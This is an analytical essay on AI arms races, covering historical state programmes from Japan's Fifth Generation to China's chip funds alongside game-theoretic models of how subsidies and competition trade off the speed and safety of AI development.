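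If *a* = *b* = 1, *k* = *l* = 0.5 and *g* = *h* = 10, then *ab* (1) exceeds *kl* (0.25), so spending settles, at 20 for each state. Half of that is reaction, since each would spend only 10 if it ignored the other. Suppose *g* then rises to 15, perhaps because a new government in A wants a drone industry. If B kept spending 20, A would settle at 25. But B adds 2.5 in response, A adds another 1.25, and so on until A spends 26.7 and B spends 23.3. B's spending has risen although its own aims have not changed, so its officials can truthfully tell their parliament that A started the increase.

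Richardson's model assumes that each state knows what the other spends. Suppose instead that A always believes B spends 50 per cent more than it really does. A's reaction to each unit of B's real spending then rises from 0.5 to 0.75. With *g* back at 10, A's mistake raises spending by both states, so that A settles at 28 and B at 24 instead of 20 each.

Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The equations assume that states react to money already spent, but real governments react to announcements and try to guess what comes next. A drone and a weather model count the same if they cost the same. The equations also leave out breakthroughs that make older weapons obsolete, published research that a rival can use, third states, and companies that outspend governments.

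Anyone who fits the equations to real budgets can also mistake a rise in the constants *g* and *h* for a race. Suppose *k* and *l* are zero, so that neither state responds to the other, and a technology boom lifts both *g* and *h* from 20 to 25. Both budgets then rise from 20 to 25 in step, just as they might in a race.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the European replies

The best-documented case of a state's programme prompting rivals to fund their own began with a civilian project. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented its plans for Fifth Generation Computer Systems, a ten-year project that started in 1982, at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The ministry wanted computers that would use many processors at once to draw conclusions from stored facts and rules, and hoped they would do this at least a thousand times faster than a typical workstation of the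 day. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, puts the planned budget at $500 million and notes that the ministry had no plans for any commercial product.

Japan spent about 57 billion yen, or roughly $320 million, on the project. Its spending in any one year was less than 1 per cent of what the country's electronics industry spent on research. The engineers built five working parallel machines and trained a generation of researchers, but cheaper general-purpose computers soon became faster than the special hardware, and the project failed commercially.

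Japan had invited Britain to take part, but a British delegation to the Tokyo conference concluded that Britain would do better to imitate the project than to join it. A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom then designed a programme for chips, software engineering, AI and how people interact with computers. The Alvey Programme ran from 1984 to 1990 and cost about £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million and firms the rest. It got universities and companies to work together and met many of its technical aims, but it did not make British computer firms more competitive. Ministers declined to pay for a successor on the same scale, partly because they had come to think that firms should fund their own near-market research.

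The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, was larger, at $1.5 billion over its first five years, half of it from the participants. The Community had been planning ESPRIT with a dozen electronics companies since the start of the decade and was running a pilot phase in 1983, before Congress had funded any of the American counter-programme. Garvey's claim that the size of the American programme inspired ESPRIT is therefore doubtful. ESPRIT researchers contributed to the JPEG standard for compressing pictures, but European computer makers kept losing ground to American and Asian ones. The programme ran in successive phases until 1998, and its work then moved into the general European research budget.

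### How DARPA sold Strategic Computing

In the autumn of 1981 Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, suggested a large increase in computer research to the agency's director, Robert Cooper. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), the main history of the resulting programme, treats Japan's unveiling of its own project at the same time as a coincidence. Kahn thought that chips, computer designs and AI were ready for rapid progress, and that university researchers had been short of money since the mid-1970s. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA had provided most of the country's support for AI since the 1960s. Japan's project therefore cannot explain why the United States funded AI, though it may explain why Congress agreed to increase the funding so much.

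Kahn and Cooper went to Japan to assess the threat and thought the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong technical path. But the Japanese project was, in Roland and Shiman's phrase, a "potent political lever" for getting new money. Kahn's draft plan of September 1982 justified the spending by competition with Japan. The draft of May 1983 replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the rival but kept the same three main fields of research.

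Congress was more worried about Japan. Much of its alarm came from Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who specialised in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human experts. In an invited speech at the Tokyo conference, he had praised the project and called for more international collaboration. Garvey recounts that Feigenbaum then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan meant to become the world's dominant industrial power through computing, and that the United States needed a large project of its own for national defence. DARPA had long funded Feigenbaum's research, so he stood to gain from the project he was recommending. He later said that the book had helped win support for it.

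In April 1983 Anthony Battista, an aide to the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start the programme, and Battista recommended spending much more. Cooper later admitted that he had used Japan "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress and had gone there to gather material. Some of the alarm was sincere. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, feared that Japanese firms would take American ideas and get to market first. But the officials who had studied the Japanese project most closely were among the least afraid of it, and they used lawmakers' fear without correcting it.

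President Reagan signed the funding into law in December 1983. Over the next ten years DARPA spent $1 billion on Strategic Computing, on top of its ordinary computer research. Cooper had insisted on concrete military applications, because he did not think Congress would pay for chips and software whose uses Kahn could not yet specify. The final plan therefore had three, one for each service:

- The Autonomous Land Vehicle would cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, find its own way round obstacles, scout a target and report back.
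- The Pilot's Associate would monitor an aircraft's systems and help the pilot with navigation, tactics and planning.
- A naval battle management system would infer the positions of enemy forces from uncertain reports, propose strikes, simulate them and draft the operational plan.

Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, calls the contest between Japan and the United States the first AI arms race. It was a technology race, since Japan was not building weapons, but the American response was largely military because the Pentagon had the money and the advocates. A state's counter-programme can therefore differ in kind from the programme that provoked it.

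### What Strategic Computing delivered, and why the money stopped

The programme did not produce the thinking machine DARPA had promised, and it finished neither the land vehicle nor the Pilot's Associate. The separate technologies did better. In *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, Salisbury (2020) finds the most success in speech recognition and language understanding, which moved from the laboratory into military and commercial use. Vision programs improved on narrow tasks but could not interpret images as quickly or accurately as people. The programme also failed to produce a general-purpose expert system, on which all three applications depended. Its most visible success was in parallel computers, although these were hard to program and the best-known manufacturer, Thinking Machines, stopped making them.

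The funding fell for reasons that had little to do with Japan. At the end of 1985 Congress cut Pentagon research, and DARPA lost $47.5 million. A new deficit law soon forced automatic cuts across the government. Reagan exempted military pay and his missile defence programme, so programmes like Strategic Computing had to absorb more of the cuts. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, had little faith in AI and moved money to the fields he thought were advancing fastest. By 1990 Strategic Computing's AI goals had disappeared.

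Japan's project continued until 1994, so if fear of Japan had been sustaining the American programme, its AI work should have lasted at least that long. In Richardson's terms, the drag of cost had grown and *g* had shrunk as the research disappointed. Competition with a rival can help a programme win its first budget without doing much to help it keep its funding later.

Britain's Alvey programme and the European Community's ESPRIT started partly as responses to Japan, and within a few years American officials were citing European research as a reason to spend more. In 1987 the White House science office proposed a new five-year, $1.74 billion programme for high-performance computing, warning that the Japanese and the Europeans were endangering the American lead.

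### An open project portrayed as a threat

Garvey argues in a 2019 *Pacific Historical Review* article that the AI race of the 1980s rested on a misrepresentation. He describes Japan's Fifth Generation as the first large national AI project free of both military influence and corporate profit motives. It was open to foreigners and aimed at public goods, but many American computer experts portrayed it as a danger to American dominance. In his account, policymakers across the developed world believed them and funded their own AI projects.

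The account of DARPA's lobbying supports him on the United States, but less well on Europe. British officials did not need an American warning to become alarmed. They heard about the project directly from the Japanese in October 1981, and the Alvey committee finished its report in 1982, before Feigenbaum and McCorduck published their book.

Historians also disagree about how harmless the project was. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, describes it as an effort to overtake the American computer industry. The project could serve that purpose even with no product planned, and it came from a ministry whose job was to make Japanese industry competitive. Japan's computer manufacturers supplied the staff of the institute that did the research. An American official could reasonably have seen the project as an industrial challenge. The claim that it endangered national defence and the belief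 that it would succeed were much harder to support. In a 1983 book review, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out that leading American researchers had made nearly the same promises for AI twenty-five years earlier.

### China's chip and AI funds

Garvey thought in 2018 that the new threat from China might be more substantial than the old one from Japan, because Beijing openly aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The dates of China's investments give a rough test of whether they are a response to American moves. Its largest investments in AI hardware have come through three national funds that buy shares in chip companies.

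| Date | Event | Size of fund |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | First Chinese chip fund | 138.7 billion yuan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | |
| July 2017 | China publishes its national AI plan | |
| April 2018 | United States cuts off the telecoms firm ZTE from American suppliers | |
| May 2019 | United States restricts sales to Huawei | |
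| October 2019 | Second chip fund | 204 billion yuan |
| October 2022 | United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| May 2024 | Third chip fund | 344 billion yuan |
| January 2025 | National AI fund | 60 billion yuan |

The first fund predates AlphaGo, ChatGPT and the export controls, and Chinese officials were not responding to an American AI programme when they created it. China was then spending more on imported chips than on imported crude oil, which was reason enough for an industrial policy. Security also played some part, since Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 had shown officials the risk of relying on American hardware.

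AlphaGo is more likely to have influenced the 2017 plan. In May of that year it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and the government published the plan two months later. Officials had started drafting it after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol but before it played Ke Jie, so the Wuzhen match may have added urgency to a plan that already existed, much as the Fifth Generation did for Kahn's. The plan had no overall budget, so it is better evidence of Beijing's ambitions than of its spending.

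The second chip fund's managers were already raising money in early 2018, before the United States acted against ZTE, although the fund itself came after the American measures against ZTE and Huawei. The third fund is the most likely to have been a reaction, since it is 69 per cent larger than the second and came nineteen months after the United States stopped selling China the best AI chips. The increase is smaller when measured per year, because the third fund has a life of fifteen years and the others have ten. Its capital comes to about 23 billion yuan a year, compared with 20 billion for the second fund and 14 billion for the first. The funds do not spend evenly over their lives, so the true increase could be larger or smaller.

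China registered the AI fund within days of a new American rule on chip exports in January 2025, too soon for the fund to have been a response to it. The fund could still be a response to ChatGPT or to the 2022 export controls. Adding its 60 billion yuan to the third chip fund's 344 billion would count some money twice, because the chip fund is one of its investors.

China's response to export controls also differs from the reaction in Richardson's model, in which state A spends more because state B does. China had to spend more on chips after 2022 because it could no longer buy the ones it wanted, and it would have had that problem even if the Pentagon had spent nothing on AI. AlphaGo and ChatGPT came from private companies. If they prompted Beijing to spend more, it was reacting to Google and OpenAI, and a treaty limiting government spending would not have prevented that reaction.

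Chinese subsidies have also influenced American funding. In January 2017 White House advisers warned that these subsidies threatened American chipmakers, and in 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52.7 billion for the industry. The law's supporters often talked about China, but they also talked about the 2021 chip shortage, which had stopped American car factories and gave Congress a reason to act that was unrelated to China.

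### The Pentagon's "AI arms race"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. In it he tells the armed forces to become "AI-first", start seven leading projects and put new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. The word "race" appears throughout the memo (Department of War, 2026), and the phrase "AI arms race" appears once, in a passage about building systems from replaceable parts.

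The memo's unclassified text mentions "adversaries" and "the enemy" but names no rival state. It attributes the pace of the race to innovation in America's own private sector and describes the United States as already ahead. This fits poorly with the standard account, in which a government speeds up because a rival is catching up. However, the memo has a classified annex that may discuss China in detail, so the lack of a named rival in the public text is only weak evidence about what worries the Pentagon.

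Hegseth put it differently in public. The strategy was one of three coordinated memos that he followed with a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for defence contractors. Asianet Newsable's *US to become 'AI-first' warfighting force to ensure military lead* quotes him as saying in the speech that America's adversaries were "running a wartime arms race" while America had been running a "peacetime science fair". The contrast with the memo resembles the 1980s, when DARPA's managers sounded more alarmed about Japan on Capitol Hill than in their own offices. A speech leaves less room for qualifications than a memo, so the contrast does not show that Hegseth was insincere.

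Language of this kind can change rules as well as budgets. Hegseth writes in his memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably a system does what its users intend). The memo sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. It also orders officials to treat obstacles to testing, certification and data sharing as they would in wartime. It gives no total for new spending.

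Arms-race rhetoric has had limited success in getting money from Congress. Lawmakers heard it all year, but their bills would still give DAWG only a small fraction of its request. Members who accept that there is a race can still doubt that a particular office is ready to spend the money.

### Telling a reaction from its alternatives

Industrial policy explains the start of several programmes at least as well as fear does. Japan in 1982 and China in 2014 both wanted stronger computer industries, and ESPRIT began with European firms that were losing market share. Lobbying explains much of what happened in Washington in 1983. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes more recent lobbying, in which officials and AI companies use the race with China as an argument against regulation. OpenAI, for example, told the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined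 to overtake America by 2030. A company that makes this argument may want lighter rules more than public money.

The private boom is the hardest alternative to rule out, because it affects every country at once. After ChatGPT, even a defence ministry with no rival in mind would have had a new product to buy and hundreds of companies trying to sell it. One test is to compare the United States and China with countries outside their rivalry. Singapore, which is not competing with anyone for military AI, announced a national AI programme of S$150 million in May 2017, two months before China published its plan. If such countries have raised their AI budgets about as fast as the two rivals have, the boom probably explains most of the increase. If the rivals have raised theirs much faster, it becomes more likely that they are reacting to each other. Nobody has yet made this comparison with military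 budgets, and their secrecy would make it difficult.

Internal documents would be better evidence than public ones. Historians could read the drafts of Kahn's proposal and interview the people who wrote them, so they know it did not originate with Japan. If a Chinese planning paper from before October 2022 set the third chip fund at 344 billion yuan, that would be strong evidence that the export controls did not cause it. What a government buys is also evidence of its motive. A government reacting to a rival would probably spend on matching or countering the rival's weapons, whereas one pursuing industrial policy would probably spend on whatever it imports most. If lobbying drove the spending, the money would probably go to the firms that lobbied, even when their products do little against the supposed threat.

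Cuts are more informative than increases, because a boom and a race both push budgets up but only a race gives a state reason to slow down when its rival does. Congress may soon provide a test. If it gives DAWG a few billion dollars or less and the PLA's AI purchases keep growing at the same rate, the PLA is probably not responding to what the Pentagon spends, though it might still be responding to what the Pentagon requested. To judge that, researchers would need to know whether Chinese planners follow the American budget process closely enough to distinguish a request from an appropriation.

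## What subsidies do to speed and safety in models of a race

When one government's programme leads a rival to fund its own, laboratories on both sides get more money. They can spend it on making their systems more capable or safer, but these aims partly conflict. The safety-performance trade-off is the extent to which a more capable system is harder or more expensive to keep safe. Nobody has measured how public money changes safety in a real AI race, so the available answers come from mathematical models in which a few competitors each decide how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. The models give different results on whether more money makes a race more dangerous.

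### Giving up safety to win

Much of the later work builds on an Oxford model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

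A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With two teams, the first one maximises

*U*₁ = *P*₁*s*₁ + (1 − *e*)*P*₂*s*₂

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two teams' chances of winning.

Suppose neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *es* more than losing. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, because in the half of cases where it wins, its AI is slightly more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(2*e*), and if µ/(2*e*) is 1 or more, both teams take every precaution. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the risk of disaster is therefore zero.

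The risk rises to one in three if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risk. It rises again, to five in twelve, if both teams know both capabilities. At *e* = 1, the leader then can't set its safety level higher than its lead without letting its rival win. If it is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5, its rival can win with a level just under 0.2, and would rather accept that level than lose. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its own level to 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

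The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when µ = 2:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it. The exception is a race in which capability matters far more than cutting corners on safety and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams then make it less likely that a weak team wins by cutting corners.

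This model does not include money, but government funding can still change its inputs. If a grant programme adds a third team to the two-team race at the top of the table, the risk rises from zero to one in three, even when the teams know nothing. Paying two teams to merge has the opposite effect.

### Cheaper computing power for everyone

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add a price, which makes theirs the closest model to public funding. Each competitor buys computing power at a price *r* per unit, uses an amount *X* to improve performance and an amount *Y* to improve safety. Two production functions turn computing power into results:

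*p* = *BX*ᵝ

*s* = *AY*ᵅ/*p*ᶿ

The constants *B* and *A* measure how productive a competitor is at each kind of research, while β and α measure how fast the results grow with more computing power. θ measures the trade-off between safety and performance. If performance rises by 1 per cent, *s* falls by about θ per cent. A negative θ would mean that more capable systems are easier to keep safe.

Here *s* is the odds of safety, so a competitor avoids causing a disaster with probability *s*/(1 + *s*). Odds of 4 mean an 80 per cent chance. The first of two competitors wins with probability

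*q*₁ = *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂)

so one with twice its rival's performance wins two times in three. Its expected payoff is

*u*₁ = σ*q*₁ − (1 − σ)*d*₁ − *r*(*X*₁ + *Y*₁)

where σ is the probability that nobody causes a disaster and *d*₁ is what a disaster would cost the first competitor. The prize for winning is 1. In the main version of the model the loser can cause a disaster too, so σ is the product of the two competitors' chances of avoiding one. In a second version only the winner can.

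Claim 1, the paper's main result about prices, is that when the competitors are identical, more expensive computing power makes the race safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. A general subsidy works like a price cut, so it makes the race more dangerous when θ is above α/β and safer when θ is below it. One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses this condition, but the claim, its figure and the arithmetic all support the version given here.

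Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that a competitor needs four times the computing power to double its performance. The dividing line is then θ = 1. If a subsidy doubles both competitors' computing power and neither changes how it divides that power, each competitor's odds of safety change by a factor of 2 to the power α − βθ. This factor is 0.84 when θ is 1.5 and 1.19 when θ is 0.5. If each competitor started with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, the pair would start with a 64 per cent chance. The subsidy would lower the pair's chance to 59 per cent when θ is 1.5 and raise it to 68 per cent when θ is 0.5.

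A laboratory could prevent the fall by spending more of its subsidy on safety. At θ = 1.5, though, it would have to multiply its computing for safety by 2.8 every time it doubled its computing for performance, and a rival that did not do so would be more likely to win.

Real competitors would change the split after a price cut, but the equations that allow for this are too complicated to solve by hand. Jensen and colleagues therefore used a computer to search for the point at which no competitor wants to change its plan, and repeated the search with many different values of the constants. Claim 1 held in every case they tested, but they have not proved it.

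Nobody has a good estimate of θ. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which language models trained to be harmless improved with size about as fast as models trained only to be helpful, which suggests that cheap computing power might do no harm. But a chatbot that declines to give dangerous advice is very different from a system capable of causing the disaster in the model, and θ could be much higher for such a system.

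Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, report that some Chinese cities have general subsidies of this kind. Beijing's city government has committed 100 million yuan a year to subsidise computing power for firms working with large AI models, and Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu have similar schemes. Their model examines the effect on consumers, who gain from such subsidies only when the costs of computing and preparing data are already fairly low. It does not include the possibility of a disaster, and many of the firms it describes adapt existing AI models for lawyers or doctors rather than racing to build the most powerful system.

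*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also raises the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. With few firms, AGI is worth having despite the danger, and extra resources can go into safety as well as speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. This model implies that a government should limit the number of competitors before funding them, whereas under Jensen and colleagues' model it would first need to know θ. The two conditions are compatible, since each model leaves out what the other varies.

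### A subsidy for one competitor

Governments usually subsidise only their own laboratories, and often just one of them. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single competitor can make the race almost perfectly safe, because its rival becomes practically unable to compete. The subsidised competitor can then stop chasing performance and spend its cheap computing power on safety.

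A moderate subsidy can make the race more dangerous. In one example, one competitor's price for computing power stays at 1 while the favourite's falls. Unless θ is low, the danger rises at first, and the race becomes safe only as the favourite's price approaches zero. This is because a modest discount lets the favourite buy more computing power while it still has a rival to beat.

The result also holds only if the prize has a fixed size. A favourite that wants a more capable system for its own sake will keep pushing after its rival has dropped out, and Jensen and colleagues accept that their claim is not strictly true in that case. Armed forces seem likely to behave this way, because a better weapon is useful to them even when no rival is close.

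If the sponsor can afford only a moderate discount, it has to choose whom to help. Jensen and colleagues tested a half-price subsidy where one competitor was twice as productive as the other. When the trade-off was fairly strong, helping the more productive competitor was best, since a bigger lead reduced the pressure on it to cut corners. When the trade-off was very strong, the safest policy was to subsidise nobody. When the trade-off was weak and either side could cause a disaster, helping the less productive competitor was better than leaving it desperate.

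In the model, subsidising the more careful laboratory often backfires. Suppose one laboratory correctly believes that safety is expensive and the other underestimates the cost. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is always better to subsidise the careful laboratory when its rival is wildly overconfident, but subsidising the rival can be safer when it is only mildly overconfident. If being careful instead means fearing a disaster more, it is better under many assumptions to subsidise the less fearful laboratory. A lead makes that laboratory less reckless, while the more fearful one will not sacrifice much safety to catch up.

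All of this advice is for a sponsor who sets prices for both competitors, and the United States and China have no such sponsor. If each state gives its own laboratory the same discount, the two targeted subsidies add up to a general one, and Claim 1 applies again. To reach the safe end of the curve, one state would have to outspend the other so heavily that the other gave up, and each side spends to prevent that outcome. A state that promised its laboratory a decisive subsidy but delivered a moderate one could end up at the most dangerous point on the curve.

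### How much faster a race goes

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assigns dates to a race among three AI companies. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for developing more capable models. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, which makes later models less dangerous, and the rest serves customers. The race starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any company ruins all three.

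The three racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all of them, chosen in their joint interest, they would finish in 69 months with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Gan explains the gap by asking what would persuade a company to accept one more month of delay. Gan measures the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, which is about 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers this hazard by 0.0025. A racing company would need a reduction of 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of this, 0.0025 comes from ordinary impatience for the reward, 0.005 from each company counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 0.075 from the contest for the prize.

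The contest's share of the gap in catastrophe risk depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. If each company first has to count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes 39 per cent of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times the relative weight to every gain from speed, including the prize.

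These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The contest's share therefore includes anything that impatience and shared danger could not explain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the contest's average share drops from 65 to 44 per cent. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, but below about 12 per cent no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race.

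Gan does not model subsidies, but some of the paper's variations resemble them. An exclusive defence contract for the leading laboratory would work like a bigger prize. When the prize triples, the companies put everything they can into research and the risk rises to 81 per cent. Contracts that every laboratory could count on would work more like an increase in the value that each company keeps, whoever wins. When that value triples and the prize stays the same, research falls to 8 per cent of computing power and the risk to 49 per cent. Adding a fourth company also raises the risk to 81 per cent, while with two companies it is 53 per cent.

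Grant recipients publish many of their results, which could slow a race. In Gan's model, companies that published every capability finding immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none of them could get ahead. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because teams in their model can see how strong a rival is but don't share what made it strong. Gan's result leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings and keep their own secret.

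### Whether a worse disaster slows the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a worse disaster does nothing to hold racers back. The model, which Tan first released in December 2025, has two states that are close to deploying AGI. The payoffs to the state that deploys first and to the one that follows are

Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

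Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Here *V* is the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, *S* the follower's share of the value, *D* each state's loss from a disaster and *I* the cost of the investment. The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better when *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

In a winner-takes-all race (*S* = 0) with π = 0.8, *I* = 10 and *D* = 200, a state will deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, but deployment does not make up for the state's own expected share of the danger until AGI is worth 62.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling *D* raises the second threshold to 112.5 and leaves the first unchanged. A subsidy that pays half of *I* lowers the first threshold to 6.25, so the state deploys even earlier.

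A state has more reason to deploy first if it believes its own AGI is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, deploying first is worth an extra 20 in avoided disaster. That is more than the whole investment, so the state would deploy even if the system had no other value.

The danger cancels out only if the sole options are to lead or to follow. It no longer does if holding back might mean that nobody deploys. Tan acknowledges a RAND model in which, as in the stag hunt, mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that this model describes the choice before a race has begun. In Gan's model, an intermediate case, each company's speed adds to the danger, so slowing down does some good, but a company that counts only part of the benefit slows down too little.

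*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Tan. In its model, two firms can respond to each other over time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms can race forever. When it is high enough, permanent racing is no longer stable, and they pause to let safety catch up. Hidden capabilities make pausing harder to sustain. Tan's model fits a government that believes its rival is about to deploy whatever happens, while Fudenberg and Koh's is closer to the situation of a government that can still see and respond to its rival's moves.

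### Paying for safety instead

A government could avoid some of these problems by subsidising safety research, but competitors may use part of the added safety to go faster. In Gan's model of a race, if every company devotes 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, the companies also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving none for customers. The risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent, whereas the same share for safety under a common rule would bring it down to 4 per cent. Making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk to 63 per cent if the companies did not speed up, but because they do, it falls only to 66 per cent.

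Fudenberg and Koh's results are slightly more encouraging, since faster safety progress makes firms more willing to pause. But firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

Subsidies look better in a model without a race. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells other firms access to its AI. Those firms bear some of the costs when the AI fails and will pay more for a safer one. In this setting, subsidies increase both safety and profits. Audits and fines also increase safety and need no extra public money, but they reduce profits and could slow adoption.

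Paying laboratories to warn others about dangers can also lead rivals to speed up. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, points out that a laboratory can prove that a capability is dangerous only after it has evidence of that capability, so rivals can learn from the warning how far the laboratory has got. A higher reward brings more warnings, but each one is also more likely to make a rival speed up. A capped reward can still lower the risk of an accident if the laboratory itself has little to lose from one.

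The government could also enter the race itself. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model gives a reason for a public project that puts safety ahead of speed, which is that private competitors may respond by becoming more cautious. Gan's figures suggest the effect would be limited. When one of the three companies slows almost to a halt, the others cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the industry gets about a quarter of the safety that a common rule would provide. These figures are for a company already in the race, though, and a public project would be an additional entrant.

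### From firms to states

Most of these models describe companies, but several of their conclusions probably apply more strongly to states. Two American laboratories can tolerate each other's success, but the US and Chinese governments may each see the other's as a lasting threat, which would put enmity closer to 1. A state that loses also has fewer ways to recover than a company, which can be bought or copy the winner.

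The danger of knowing too much about a rival depends on how much luck affects the race. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) rebuilds the Oxford model for two states and adds luck, so that the state with the better score usually wins but not always. In this version, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is still more dangerous than secrecy when a small lead almost guarantees victory. It becomes safer than secrecy when luck matters more, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

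Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had 4 to its 40. Accurate information about a close rival can also speed a state up. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in satellites, and the United States revived a satellite project it had neglected. Both cases are good evidence that beliefs about a rival change a state's speed, but weaker evidence about safety, because neither shows how many precautions engineers dropped.

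The governments in the previous section also reacted to announcements, while the competitors in Jensen and colleagues' model know each other's costs exactly and choose at the same time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on rival countries, simulates how a follower state catches up, but the state's research and safety programme is fixed in advance, so it does not learn from the leader and change course. Learning from a rival can also slow a race. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may deploy too early to be first, but may also wait too long because they would rather let a rival find out what goes wrong.

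Real players may not calculate in this way. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which each company advances one step per round if it acts safely and one and a half if it does not. Acting unsafely carries a growing risk that the company will lose everything if it finishes first. Leading language models tended towards extreme strategies, while people varied much more. Most of the theoretical models assume that players are identical and all make the same choice.

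Private money is a larger omission for the United States. Federal AI spending in 2024 equalled about 2 per cent of private investment in American AI the following year. Even if all of it bought computing power and none replaced private spending, an extra 2 per cent would lower the odds of safety in the θ = 1.5 example by only about 0.5 per cent. On those assumptions, cancelling every federal AI grant and contract would make almost no difference to how safely the leading companies work. The effect could be much larger in China and in weapons research, where public money is a bigger share of the total.

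Jensen and colleagues also assume that competitors buy only computing power, whereas real grants pay for people and data too. If safety research needs skilled people more than chips, cheap chips would favour performance even where θ is low, and a fellowship programme for safety researchers might favour safety. A model with two inputs could test this.

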